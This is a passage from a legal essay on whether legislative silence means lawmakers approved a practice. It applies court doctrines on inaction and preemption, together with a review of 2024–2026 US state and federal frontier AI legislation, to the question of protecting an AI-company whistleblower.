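The *Murphy* majority said that a change to at-will employment should come from the legislature, but the same court had adopted the at-will rule by itself. In *Martin v. New York Life*, the head of the insurance company's real estate department, who earned $10,000 a year, was dismissed in 1892 and sued for the rest of the year's pay. English courts would have presumed that a hiring with no fixed term was for a year. The Court of Appeals instead followed Horace Wood's treatise on employment law, which said that such a hiring was presumptively at will. The court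 heard the case on December 5, 1895, and decided it two weeks later in a short opinion.

Meyer called the origin of the rule "bizarre" because the cases Wood cited did not support it. The majority in *Weiner* had mentioned the same criticism. But the law professors Mayer Freed and Daniel Polsby argued in 1990 that Wood's cases supported him better than his critics said. Whether or not Wood was right, no New York legislature had voted for his rule.

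A court made the rule in 1895, which is a problem for the argument that deferring to a silent legislature just means obeying law that already has democratic authority. The court held no hearings and did not study how the rule would affect workers or employers. If judges lack the means to decide whether to change the rule, they also lacked the means to choose it in the first place.

The defender's best reply is that the legislature has since had plenty of time to object. New York's lawmakers had forbidden employers to dismiss people for serving on a jury, opposing discrimination or complaining about breaches of the Labor Law. Legislators who keep writing exceptions to the at-will rule presumably accept the rule itself. Meyer, who thought both courts and legislatures declare public policy, cited these exceptions as another reason to leave the new claim to lawmakers. Employers had also relied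 on the at-will rule for almost a century.

The reply has some force, but it again relies on treating legislative silence as approval, this time of a judge-made rule. The point about origins also matters less in California, where a statute, section 2922, contains the at-will rule. Even there, courts created the claim for wrongful discharge in violation of public policy, and the legislature has left it in place.

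### Legislative inertia

Legislative inertia is the tendency of existing law to stay in place, even when most people want a change, because new law must pass many hurdles. In *A Common Law for the Age of Statutes* (1982), the Yale law professor Guido Calabresi argued that this inertia often keeps statutes in force long after they have lost the support needed to pass them again. He proposed letting courts revise a statute that no longer fit the rest of the law, much as they revise their own precedents. The legislature could then restore the statute, so the court would decide only which side had to overcome the inertia.

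Easterbrook rejects Calabresi's proposal, arguing that legislators and a president approved the old statute, while nobody has approved a judge's guess about what they would do today. American courts have never openly adopted the proposal. But the AI employee needs much less than Calabresi wanted. The employee needs a court to revise a judge-made rule about dismissal, which is ordinary judicial work and doesn't require changing a statute.

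Rosalind Dixon, an Australian constitutional scholar, answers Waldron more directly in *The Core Case for Weak-Form Judicial Review* (2017). Waldron assumes a legislature in reasonably good working order when he argues against letting courts overturn statutes. Dixon replies that even a legislature that works well has blind spots, where it fails to foresee how a law will affect some people. It also has burdens of inertia, where it leaves a known problem alone, perhaps because other subjects win more votes or because raising the problem would split the governing party. She wants courts to respond with rulings that the legislature can easily revise.

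Dixon writes about constitutional rights, and a private employee who loses a job over a safety report usually has no constitutional claim against the employer. But her account still explains how a legislature can fail to act even when nobody is acting in bad faith. Senator Barrasso was describing a burden of inertia when he mentioned the short calendar as an obstacle to an AI bill.

Legislators may also find it convenient not to act. According to the Federalist Society essay, Congress sometimes avoids blame by writing vague laws or not updating old ones, so that courts have to settle the hard questions. If courts meanwhile defer to Congress, neither decides. The essay suggests that Congress should pass short laws that only cancel a court's reading of a statute, because it is easier to unite people against an idea than behind one. If that is right, lawmakers who opposed a ruling that protected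 whistleblowers might cancel it more easily than supporters could pass the same protection from scratch.

### Setting the default against the side that can change it

Elhauge gives the most careful account of what courts should do about this difference. His account uses default rules, which apply until the legislature says otherwise. Courts often use default rules for contracts too. If a contract doesn't state when the buyer must pay, for instance, payment is due on delivery, because most people who make contracts would want that.

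In *Preference-Eliciting Statutory Default Rules*, Elhauge (2002) considers why many of the rules judges use to read unclear statutes go against what lawmakers probably prefer. He argues that a court can sometimes serve lawmakers better by choosing the reading they are less likely to want, if the side that loses under it can get the legislature to respond. Lawmakers then settle the question themselves, so nobody has to guess what they want.

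He gives the example of *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), in which the Supreme Court interpreted statutes in favour of the trial rights of detainees at Guantánamo Bay. The detainees had almost no political influence, while the government had a great deal, and Congress overrode the decision within four months. Had the Court ruled against the detainees, Congress would probably have done nothing, and the meaning of its silence would still be disputed.

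An invented example shows how the idea might apply to AI whistleblowers. Suppose there is a 0.4 chance that lawmakers want to protect employees who report dangers that break no law, and a 0.6 chance that they don't. A court has to choose a default. If it wrongly denies protection, the legislature has only a 0.1 chance of correcting the mistake, because the harm falls on the public and few voters will hear about it. That chance rises to 0.6 if the court wrongly grants protection, because the burden falls on companies, whose lobbyists will bring it up.

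| Default rule | Chance it is wrong at first | Chance that lawmakers leave a wrong rule in place | Chance it ends up wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Protection | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.24 |

A protective default is less likely to end up wrong, even though it is the worse guess about what lawmakers want. The calculation assumes that both mistakes are equally bad and that the legislature corrects only wrong defaults. It also leaves out the harm a wrong rule does before anyone corrects it.

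The result is fairly sensitive to the numbers. With these chances of correction, protection is the better default if the chance that lawmakers want it is above about 0.31. The answer would reverse if a wrongly protective rule did more than one and a half times as much harm as a wrongly unprotective one, or if the chance of correcting a mistake that hurts the public rose above 0.4. The AI industry's poor results in the 2026 midterms suggest that 0.6 may be too high for the chance of correcting a mistake that hurts companies, which would also have to get a bill past the usual hurdles. If both kinds of mistake were equally easy to correct, the court should go with its best guess and deny protection. Elhauge's theory applies only when the difference in the likelihood of correction is significant.

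He defines what lawmakers want as what the legislative process, including its committees and vetoes, would enact if it resolved the question. A bill that most members support but the president would successfully veto does not count. The theory therefore helps people whose question the legislature never resolves, but not those who would lose if it did. This also means that applying the theory doesn't require deciding how much influence an industry should have.

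Montana gives some idea of how this can work in employment law. Meyer lists its Supreme Court among those that had recognised a duty of good faith towards at-will employees by the early 1980s. Some juries then awarded large sums, and employers and insurers asked the legislature for relief. In 1987 it passed a law that limited damages, generally to four years' pay, but also required good cause for dismissing employees who had completed a probationary period. The courts had set the default against employers, who got the legislature to act within a few years. Neither side would have had reason to propose the resulting compromise while it was winning.

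Employers bore the burden of that default in the meantime, and a court can't be sure that a legislature will respond at all. Elhauge was also writing about unclear statutes, so applying his theory where there is no statute extends it. The theory doesn't justify reading section 1102.5 to cover reports of lawful danger, because the section's wording is clear. The extension is most plausible for the judge-made claim of wrongful discharge, and only if lawmakers have left open whether such reports deserve protection. If they limited section 1102.5 to lawbreaking because they had considered reports of lawful danger and wanted to exclude them, they have already decided the question and a court doesn't need a default.

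## How courts tell a deliberate gap from an undecided question

American courts have long experience with the argument that Congress decided a question by doing nothing. Typically, a court or an agency has interpreted a statute, Congress has left that interpretation alone, and one side says Congress must have agreed with it. The Supreme Court has accepted this argument in dozens of cases and rejected it in nearly as many. The cases aren't entirely consistent, but they give some guidance on when inaction amounts to a decision.

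### Three doctrines

In *Interpreting Legislative Inaction*, Eskridge (1988) sorted the Supreme Court's cases on legislative inaction since the Second World War into three doctrines. Under the acquiescence rule, Congress probably accepts a reading of a statute if it leaves that reading in place. Under the reenactment rule, Congress adopts the settled reading of a statute when it passes the statute again without relevant changes. Under the rejected-proposal rule, courts won't read into a statute something that Congress, one of its chambers or even a committee has turned down.

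Eskridge illustrates three kinds of legislative inaction with a woman who sends a helper out for "soupmeat". The helper brings beef and she says nothing, which is acquiescence. She gives the same order every week for a year and gets beef every time, which is reenactment. Then her spouse suggests chicken, and she asks for soupmeat again, which is a rejected proposal. After all this, it is fairly safe to conclude that she means beef. But Eskridge doubts that Congress is much like her. Its membership changes every two years, its two chambers have to agree before it can act, and it hears much more from organised groups than from everyone else.

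The Court doesn't apply any of the doctrines automatically. When the justices rely on inaction, they usually point to evidence that Congress knew about an interpretation of the law and deliberated about it. In a 1978 case from Sheffield, Alabama, they had to decide whether cities needed federal approval under the Voting Rights Act to change their election rules. The Attorney General had long said that they did. Before Congress renewed the Act in 1975, a Justice Department official explained this policy at hearings in both chambers, and both committees' reports assumed it. The Court held that Congress had adopted the Attorney General's interpretation.

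When the justices refuse to rely on Congress's inaction, they usually cite its lack of attention to the issue. In *Zuber v. Allen* (1969), the Agriculture Department's reading of a law on milk prices was unclear, and nobody could show that Congress had ever heard of it. The Court remarked that inaction by Congress often indicates "unawareness, preoccupation, or paralysis".

### Baseball and Bob Jones University

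The strongest examples of courts treating inaction as a deliberate choice are *Flood v. Kuhn* (1972) and *Bob Jones University v. United States* (1983). In 1922 the Supreme Court had held that baseball games were not interstate commerce, which exempted the sport from the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law. Baseball then became a national business, and the Court applied the Act to boxing and football. Curt Flood, an outfielder, challenged the reserve system that tied players to their clubs. The Court conceded that baseball was interstate commerce but kept the exemption because of Congress's "positive inaction". Members had introduced more than fifty bills between 1957 and 1965 and held extensive hearings. Two bills passed one chamber, but none became law, and most of the bills would have widened the exemption.

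The *Bob Jones* case arose from the Internal Revenue Service's announcement in 1970 that it would no longer treat private schools that discriminated by race as tax-exempt charities. Congress held its first hearing on the policy within a month. Members introduced at least thirteen bills to overturn it, but none got out of committee. In 1976 Congress denied tax exemptions to social clubs that discriminated by race, and the committee reports on that law endorsed the policy on schools. The Court upheld the policy mainly because of the statute's purpose and the national policy against racial discrimination, but it also treated Congress's conduct as significant support.

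The 1976 law makes *Bob Jones* a better example than *Flood*, because Congress had built on the policy in a statute of its own. But Eskridge faulted the Court for not explaining why inaction by Congress should count as approval after 1970 but not before. Until then the tax authorities had read the same words the opposite way, and Congress had left that reading alone too, even though a member introduced a bill against it in 1965.

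The two cases also involved an existing statute and a settled interpretation of it, and frontier AI mostly lacks both. In each case, we can identify exactly what Congress left alone: baseball's exemption in one and the tax authorities' policy on schools in the other. Someone who says Congress has accepted the release of dangerous models can't point to anything similar, because Congress has no interpretation to accept until a court or an agency has interpreted a statute as allowing the release.

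### Why bills fail

Even when a statute has a settled interpretation, it is hard to tell what legislative inaction means. In *Flood*, the Court concluded that Congress did not want the antitrust laws to cover baseball's reserve system. Eskridge lists other explanations for the same facts. Members of one chamber may have thought baseball's exemption fair only if every sport had it, while members of the other disliked it altogether. One chamber may have approved of it while the other didn't care. Or neither may have approved, and one chamber may have voted for a wider exemption to please the team owners, knowing that the other would block it.

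The owners were few, rich and well organised. The fans who paid too much for tickets were not organised, and the players' association wasn't a major force until after 1966, by which time Congress had stopped considering the bills. So members of Congress had heard mostly from people who wanted the exemption kept or widened. Eskridge suggests that courts should be slower to infer that Congress approved of a reading when the people it hurt had no effective way to ask Congress to change it.

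According to Tribe's *Toward a Syntax of the Unsaid* (1982), teaching materials from the 1950s by the Harvard law professors Henry Hart and Albert Sacks listed a dozen reasons why a legislature might leave a court's decision alone, such as parliamentary tactics or the pressure of more important business. Hart and Sacks concluded that a court can't infer approval because it can't tell which of these reasons applied.

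Congress can take years to overturn a ruling it dislikes, so the lack of a new law does not necessarily mean it approves. In *Grove City College v. Bell* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a federal ban on sex discrimination in education covered only the programmes that received federal money, not the whole college. Hardly anyone in Congress defended the ruling. The House passed a bill to overturn it that year, but a filibuster killed it in the Senate. Two House committees approved another bill in the next Congress, but it never reached the floor. In 1987 fifty-one senators, a majority, sponsored a third bill, which took a year to pass. President Reagan vetoed it, and Congress overrode the veto in March 1988.

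Justice Scalia listed rival explanations for congressional inaction in his 1987 dissent in *Johnson v. Transportation Agency*. The majority in that case reaffirmed a 1979 ruling that federal employment law allowed voluntary affirmative action. It assumed the earlier reading was correct because Congress had not amended the statute and nobody had even proposed an amendment. Scalia called "vindication by congressional inaction" a canard. The majority answered that when Congress declines to correct the Court's reading of a statute, that can sometimes be as significant as a correction.

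In *Flood* the Court had inferred Congress's approval from more than fifty failed bills, and in *Johnson* it inferred approval from the absence of any bills. If both count as approval, it is hard to imagine any record of inaction that would count as disapproval. Eskridge had a simpler explanation for the lack of bills after the 1979 ruling. Unions and employers liked the ruling because it protected them from lawsuits, civil-rights groups liked it too, and the white working-class men who lost out had no organisation to lobby for them.

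### How much evidence silence provides

Daniel Farber, another law professor, defended a modest version of the inference. He argued that Congress leaves alone the readings it approves of and sometimes overturns those it doesn't, so inaction makes approval more likely, even if it has many other possible explanations.

Eskridge replied with an example that uses 58 marbles in three urns. A white marble stands for Congress leaving a reading alone, and a black one for Congress overturning it. The urn for a Congress that approves of the reading holds four white marbles. The urn for one that disapproves holds two white and two black, because procedural hurdles stop it from overturning the reading half the time. The urn for a Congress that doesn't know or doesn't care holds 44 white and six black. Four of the 50 white marbles are in the urn for approval, so if a marble drawn at random from all 58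 is white, the chance that Congress approves is 8 percent.

Inaction is evidence of approval, as Farber says, because drawing a white marble raises the chance of approval above the initial 7 percent or so. But it is very weak evidence, as Eskridge says. The numbers are invented, but changing them shows why courts look for signs that Congress considered the question. Suppose hearings prove that Congress knew and cared about it, which rules out the last urn. Four of the remaining six white marbles then stand for approval, so the chance rises to 67 percent. If a Congress that disapproved were also sure to get a vote and win it, all the marbles in its urn would be black, and a white marble would make approval certain. So inaction is good evidence of approval only when lawmakers knew about the question and could have changed the law.

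### Whether inaction can have legal effect

Some critics think that courts should ignore inaction even when they can tell what it means. In *The Sounds of Silence*, Morrison bases this argument on bicameralism, the constitutional requirement that both chambers of Congress agree on a bill before it becomes law. Morrison was the lawyer for Jagdish Chadha, whose 1983 case ended the legislative veto, which had let a single chamber overturn certain decisions by executive officials. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only through the full procedure for making a law. Morrison reasons that if a formal vote by one chamber has no legal effect, Congress's failure to vote can't have any either.

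Morrison is writing about disputes over presidential power. He sets aside disputes over how to read a statute, because there Congress has at least passed some words for a court to interpret. Unlike a president, a private company doesn't normally need Congress to grant it a power before it acts. Morrison illustrates the difference with a story from a Navy training cruise. He took his ice cream up on deck, and an older midshipman asked who had told him he could eat it there. Morrison said nobody had, but nobody had told him he couldn't. That would have been a good answer in civilian life, but in the Navy he needed permission.

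Nobody had said anything about ice cream in either setting, but he was free in only one because the background rules differed. Like the civilian, an AI company that releases a model no law forbids has what von Wright called weak permission.

Tribe thinks legislative silence has only two proper uses in law. It can have legal effect when some other rule gives it one. For example, a president can't make a treaty without the Senate's consent, so a treaty fails if the Senate does nothing, whatever senators think of it. Silence can also help explain words that a legislature did enact, as when lawmakers reuse a phrase that courts have already interpreted. Bailey, writing about Parliament, similarly concluded that inferences from inaction alone are deeply flawed, but that inaction may be part of the context in which lawmakers passed a statute.

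Judges who ignore this advice can reach almost any result. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Congress had rejected a proposal to authorise such seizures in 1947, and several justices treated that refusal as binding on the president. Felix Frankfurter was one of them, though he had written in 1940 that judges "walk on quicksand" when they look for a legal principle in the absence of legislation. In 1981 the Court considered President Carter's agreement to suspend Americans' lawsuits against Iran in return for the release of hostages. No statute authorised that either, but this time the Court found that Congress had accepted it. Tribe objects that the justices attributed both results to Congress and so avoided explaining which constitutional rule they were applying.

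Courts can also reverse the effect of silence without Congress doing anything. Cecot (2024), in *The Meaning of “Silence”*, describes how this happened to federal agencies. In its *Chevron* decision of 1984, the Supreme Court let agencies fill gaps in the statutes they administered, and said that "it matters not" whether Congress had left a gap on purpose. In 2022 the Court held that an agency can't decide a major question unless Congress has clearly authorised it to. A gap on such a question had once let the agency act and now prevented it from acting. (The Court overruled *Chevron* itself in June 2024.)

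Rotenberg (1992), in *Congressional Silence in the Supreme Court*, points out that the justices turn down most of the appeals that reach them and insist that a refusal to hear a case does not indicate who should have won. Rotenberg argues that courts should treat inaction by Congress the same way, because there is no realistic way to find out why each member of a large group failed to act.

### Federal decisions not to regulate

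All these cases start from a statute that somebody has interpreted or a power that a president has claimed. The preemption cases are closer to frontier AI because they involve activities that federal law has not regulated. A state tries to regulate such an activity, or an injured person sues over it, and a company argues that the federal government chose to leave it unregulated.

The best precedent for companies is a sentence in *Arkansas Electric Cooperative Corp. v. Arkansas Public Service Commission* (1983). The Court let Arkansas regulate the wholesale rates of a rural electricity cooperative, but it also wrote that a federal decision to forgo regulation may imply "an authoritative federal determination that the area is best left unregulated". It said such a determination would override state law just as a regulation would.

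Oil companies relied on that sentence five years later. Congress had imposed petroleum price controls after the 1973 embargo and later set them to expire in September 1981. In 1986 Puerto Rico taxed oil refiners, stopped wholesalers from passing the tax on to retailers, and limited wholesalers' profit margins. The companies argued that Congress had replaced price controls with a free market, which Puerto Rico had to respect. They had some evidence, since members of Congress had spoken in favour of a free market when debating the end of controls.

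In *Puerto Rico Department of Consumer Affairs v. Isla Petroleum Corp.* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the argument without dissent. Justice Scalia's opinion accepted that Congress could require a free market, but only through a statute. "Unenacted approvals, beliefs, and desires are not laws," he wrote. He read *Arkansas Electric* narrowly. A court may infer that states must leave part of a field alone if Congress regulates the field comprehensively and deliberately leaves that part without controls. Without that limit, any deliberate federal inaction could override state law, which he thought plainly wrong. He agreed with the federal government's lawyers that the end of price controls did not override state law, because no statute gave it that effect.

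*Isla Petroleum* counts against treating silence on AI as permission. The oil companies had better evidence of permission than AI companies do, because Congress had voted on a date for federal price controls to end and its members had explained why. Puerto Rico was still allowed to regulate prices.

*Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002) involved an even clearer decision not to regulate. Jeanne Sprietsma fell from a motorboat in 1995, and its propeller killed her. Her husband sued Mercury Marine, the motor's maker, for selling it without a propeller guard. The company replied that the Coast Guard had decided in 1990 not to require guards, after an advisory subcommittee investigated the subject. According to FindLaw's summary of the decision, the Court held that this choice left the law on propeller guards the same as before the investigation and was fully consistent with an intention to let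 the states regulate. The husband's lawsuit could therefore go ahead.

The Coast Guard weighed the facts and chose not to require propeller guards on every boat. Believers in democratic deference say Congress has made the same kind of choice about frontier AI. But the Coast Guard's decision did not settle whether selling a motor without a guard was acceptable, and a jury was free to find that it wasn't. So even a deliberate refusal to forbid something can leave open whether it is wrong.

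The U.S. Supreme Court took the same approach in 2026 in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.* Winston Hencely, a soldier, was wounded in 2016 when an employee of the contractor Fluor set off a suicide bomb on an American base in Afghanistan, and he sued Fluor for negligence under South Carolina law (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The Court let him sue even though the case involved a war, a military base and a federal contract. It held that state law has to yield only to the Constitution, a valid federal statute or a treaty, and none of these expressly barred his claim. Legal Planet's *An Encouraging Signal About Federal Preemption* notes that the six justices in the majority included conservatives and liberals.

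A defender of deference could fairly object that these cases are about federalism, and that a ruling on whether a state may regulate does not cover an employee. But the deference argument works only if the absence of a federal rule means that the release is acceptable, so that nobody has grounds to report it. If state legislators may still forbid the release, and a jury may still find it negligent, then Congress has not settled for everyone else whether it is acceptable. Those legislators and jurors would also need the employee's information to make their decisions.

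### Silence as a wish for free trade

An older group of cases is more favourable to companies. In *Welton v. Missouri* (1876), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that required pedlars to have a licence to sell goods made in other states but not goods made in Missouri. Congress had passed no rules on the subject, and the Court treated that silence as equivalent to a declaration that trade between the states should be free.

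The Court repeated the idea in *Leisy v. Hardin* (1890), when it held that Iowa could not apply its liquor ban to beer brought from Illinois in its original packages. As Tribe recounts, the majority took Congress's silence to mean that it wanted such trade to be "free and untrammelled". The dissenters noted that Congress had long known about state restrictions on liquor and done nothing, and they inferred that Congress accepted them. Within four months, Congress responded with a law that made liquor subject to state rules as soon as it arrived, which showed that the majority had misread what Congress wanted, at least about liquor.

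The law professor Thomas Reed Powell made fun of these cases in 1938. He wrote that the states could regulate when Congress was "silently silent" but not when it was "silently vocal", and that only an expert could tell the difference.

The rule from *Welton* survives, but courts no longer have to base it on a guess about what Congress wants. They infer from Congress's constitutional power over interstate commerce that states may not discriminate against goods from elsewhere or burden interstate trade too heavily, unless Congress allows it. Tribe recommends treating this openly as a constitutional rule that applies when Congress has said nothing. The rule is fairly narrow. In 2023 the Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers had been confined in small pens, even if the farm was in another state. The rule protects sellers from states that favour their own producers,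 and it has no bearing on whether a product is safe.

### A test for deliberate silence

No court has set out a single test for telling a deliberate gap from an undecided question. But the cases and their critics support asking four things:

1. **Attention.** Did lawmakers know about the particular conduct?
2. **Choice.** Did they choose between real options, at least one of which would have changed the law?
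3. **Text.** Did they enact words that express the choice?
4. **Reliance.** Have people and officials built on a settled answer?

Lawmakers' silence suggests a deliberate choice only if enough of them had considered the specific conduct in dispute. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Bush administration wiretapped people without the court orders that a 1978 statute required. It defended the programme partly by arguing that members of Congress had known about it and had not objected. But as Morrison describes, only a few members had been briefed, and they couldn't bring staff, take notes or discuss the matter with colleagues. Their silence was therefore not evidence of what Congress as a whole would have thought.

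A vote shows a deliberate choice only if it was on the right question and could have gone the other way. In *Runyon v. McCrary* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a civil-rights law from 1866 applied to private discrimination. It cited the Senate's rejection of an amendment in 1972 as a clear sign that Congress agreed. Eskridge found that the amendment had failed on a tie, 33 to 33, and that a thirty-fourth supporter was on the floor but didn't vote because of an arrangement with an absent colleague. The amendment's sponsor had also mainly wanted to stop employees from bringing several lawsuits over the same complaint, and had not asked the Senate to decide whether the 1866 law covered private discrimination. The vote was therefore poor evidence that Congress agreed with the Court's reading of the law.

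Attention and choice together are good evidence that lawmakers made a decision, but *Isla Petroleum* and *Sprietsma* show that a decision doesn't necessarily bind anyone else. It needs a legal text to do that. Section 230 is such a text, so it can stop a user from suing an online service for what somebody else posted. A text also lets people check how far the decision goes without relying on a Speaker's press conference or a senator's recollection.

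Reliance can justify leaving a rule alone even if Congress never approved of it. Eskridge thinks it explains the Court's cases better than the idea that Congress agreed with every reading it left in place. If an authoritative reading has stood for years, and people have arranged their affairs around it and officials have based other rules on it, overturning it would be disruptive, so it is reasonable to leave that to Congress. This is probably the best defence of *Flood*, since the clubs had run their business under the exemption for fifty years. But Eskridge would not protect an unsettled reading that nobody has relied on. A company that has merely noticed the absence of a rule has no authoritative reading to rely on.

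Whether a gap in the law looks deliberate can change when a legislature acts. When New York's highest court ruled against Joseph Murphy in 1983, the state's failed whistleblower bills showed little more than that legislators had paid attention to the issue. The statute they passed in 1984 gave courts evidence of what the legislature had chosen and a text to interpret.

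## What American lawmakers have and have not decided about frontier AI

Since 2024, two state legislatures have voted to forbid releases like the one in LawAI's example, a president has revoked an order to make companies report such test results, and the Senate has voted almost unanimously on whether states may regulate AI. None of these acts decided that a company may release a model that gives extremely effective help with a biological weapon.

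### California's veto and SB 53

California's SB 1047 would have prohibited developers from making an AI model available if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Both houses of the legislature passed it by wide margins, but Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024.

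Newsom's veto message criticized the bill's design without defending such releases. He objected that the bill picked out models by cost and size, when a smaller model might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored how risky a model's use was. But he agreed with the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and he asked a group of academics for advice, which led to the report by Bommasani and colleagues. He therefore rejected this bill but left the broader question of regulation for later. The legislature could have overridden him by a two-thirds vote in each house, but no California legislature has overridden a governor in over forty years, so its failure to try is weak evidence of what members thought.

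The postponement ended exactly a year later, on September 29, 2025, when Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. The law took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they measure and reduce catastrophic risk, and how they take the results into account when deciding whether to release a model. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state. The law protects some whistleblowers, but it does not ban dangerous releases.

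SB 53 closed the gap that Bommasani and colleagues had pointed out, which let a company break its own safety policy without breaking any law. If the company in LawAI's example had promised in its framework not to release a model that helps people make biological weapons, the release would now be illegal in California. The release might well be legal if the framework had set a higher threshold or promised only to weigh the test results.

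The argument that lawmakers deliberately permitted the risk has more support in SB 53 than in anything Congress has done. California's lawmakers considered a ban in 2024. A year later, they regulated the same companies and the same decisions but left out the ban. A court applying the rejected-proposal rule would rightly be reluctant to read the ban into SB 53.

But the legislature had voted for the ban, and dropped it after the governor refused to sign it. SB 53 also doesn't entitle developers to release whatever their frameworks allow. It requires companies to report serious incidents to the state, and it orders a yearly review of which developers and models it should cover. Lawmakers would have had less reason to include these provisions if they had decided that the releases were acceptable. The best reading of the statute is that lawmakers decided to require disclosure first and left the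 question of a ban open.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York followed a similar path. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislative leaders agreed to amend it. The amendments, which the legislature passed in 2026, removed the ban and replaced most of the text with duties close to California's. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

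New York's record supports the permission reading slightly better than California's, because the legislature itself voted to remove the ban. Members had a real but narrow choice between accepting the governor's version and risking no law at all. A legislator who wanted the ban could vote for the amendments because disclosure was better than nothing, without deciding that the ban was wrong.

Illinois lawmakers also passed a frontier safety bill in 2026, shortly before the release of a federal draft that would have replaced all three states' rules. *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, found that the draft's main duties closely matched those in the state laws.

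### The fight over preemption

The only recorded vote in which nearly the whole Senate took a position on AI regulation concerned the states' power to regulate AI. In May 2025 the House passed a large budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI rules for ten years. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called a ten-year ban "too blunt", according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Senator Cruz tied the ban to federal money and negotiated a shorter version with Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. She then withdrew her support and moved to strike the ban, and on July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

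In a roll-call vote, senators chose to strike the preemption provision rather than leave AI alone nationally. Had Congress wanted to free frontier companies from regulation, it could have done so by passing that provision. The vote let the states keep legislating for the time being, but it is weak evidence of what senators thought about dangerous models. Cruz voted to strike his own provision once the deal had collapsed, and he went on arguing for preemption afterwards. Like the vote on the 1972 amendment that the Supreme Court relied on in *Runyon*, this one reflected tactics as well as opinions.

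President Trump tried to discourage state AI laws. On December 11, 2025, after an attempt to put preemption into the annual defence bill failed, he signed an order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court and the Commerce Department to list burdensome ones. The order also threatened some states' broadband funding. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes the federal government as actively opposing state rules on frontier AI.

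The December order did not override any state law. It directed the president's advisers to prepare legislation that would, which shows that its drafters knew the limits of an order. It expressed a clear preference about who should regulate AI but took no position on whether a company may release a particular dangerous model.

### An order revoked and two models withdrawn

On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked an order that President Biden had signed in 2023. Biden's order required the Commerce Department to make developers of the most powerful models report the results of their safety tests, including tests of whether a model made it easier for people outside governments to develop biological weapons. Three days after revoking it, Trump ordered agencies to undo anything they had done under it that hindered American dominance in AI.

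Removing the reporting duty is the closest thing in the federal record to a considered decision in favour of regulatory restraint. The administration addressed a specific duty, gave a reason for ending it, and put the decision in writing. If the duty had stayed in force, LawAI's company would have had to send the government its alarming test results, and the employee would have had much less to reveal. But withdrawing a duty to report a danger isn't the same as approving the danger. Congress also took no part, since one president created the duty and the next removed it, and a later president could restore it.

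In June 2026 Trump signed an order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. According to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, the order called for companies to give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Then, on June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. At the government's request, OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6. Lawfare's analysis called the result a licensing system in practice.

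By that month, officials had used the export laws, a general power from Congress, to stop two releases, at least for a while, so the government had not accepted whatever frontier companies chose to release. But Congress had not judged the releases either. It had written those laws to control what goes abroad and had not voted on these models. The terms of the voluntary reviews are also hard to examine. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026) reported that the non-profit Protect Democracy had sued to make the administration release the testing framework.

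Trump has since given two reasons for opposing new restrictions. In September 2026 he called the warnings about AI a "hoax", and he also posted that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies, as Roll Call reported. Calling the warnings a hoax would be a judgment that the danger isn't real. The claim about existing powers implies that officials can stop a dangerous release without a new law, but it gives little reason to think that every release is acceptable.

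### The federal bills

Members of Congress have proposed many ways to deal with dangerous models. The table compares the main federal proposals by who would decide whether such a model stays on the market. None had become law by early December 2026.

| Proposal | Who would decide about a dangerous model | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal, 2025) | The developer could not release it without federal testing | Referred to committee |
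| Great American AI Act (Obernolte and Trahan, June 2026) | The developer, under a published framework | Discussion draft, later reworked |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and Trahan, July 2026) | The developer, with outside audits | Referred to committee |
| Kill-switch bill (Lieu and Moran) | The developer at first, but the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown | Not passed |
| Kill-switch bill (Kennedy) | The developer, which would also control the switch | Not passed |
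| Senate duty-of-care draft (Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar) | The government could block a release, and the developer could go to court | No published text |
| Cantwell's framework (October 2026) | The developer could not release it until an independent audit confirmed that it met federal standards | Principles only |

The bills from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, went furthest towards a detailed law. Their 269-page first draft would have overridden, for three years, state laws that specifically regulated the development of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A document from Trahan's office listed California's, New York's and Illinois's frontier laws as ones the bill would "federalize", with state attorneys general still able to enforce the new federal standards.

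Most of the opposition was about preemption. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), said the draft turned the states' minimum protections into a federal maximum. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*. Republican Representative Chip Roy of Texas called preemption a "non-starter", as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported.

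The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the draft and introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. Trahan's office said in a press release carried by Capitol Releases that the sponsors had narrowed the preemption clause, and that the consumer group Public Knowledge, which had opposed the draft, now endorsed the bill. ARI still objected that the clause might reach beyond catastrophic risk, would take effect years before the new system of private auditors was ready, and had no end date.

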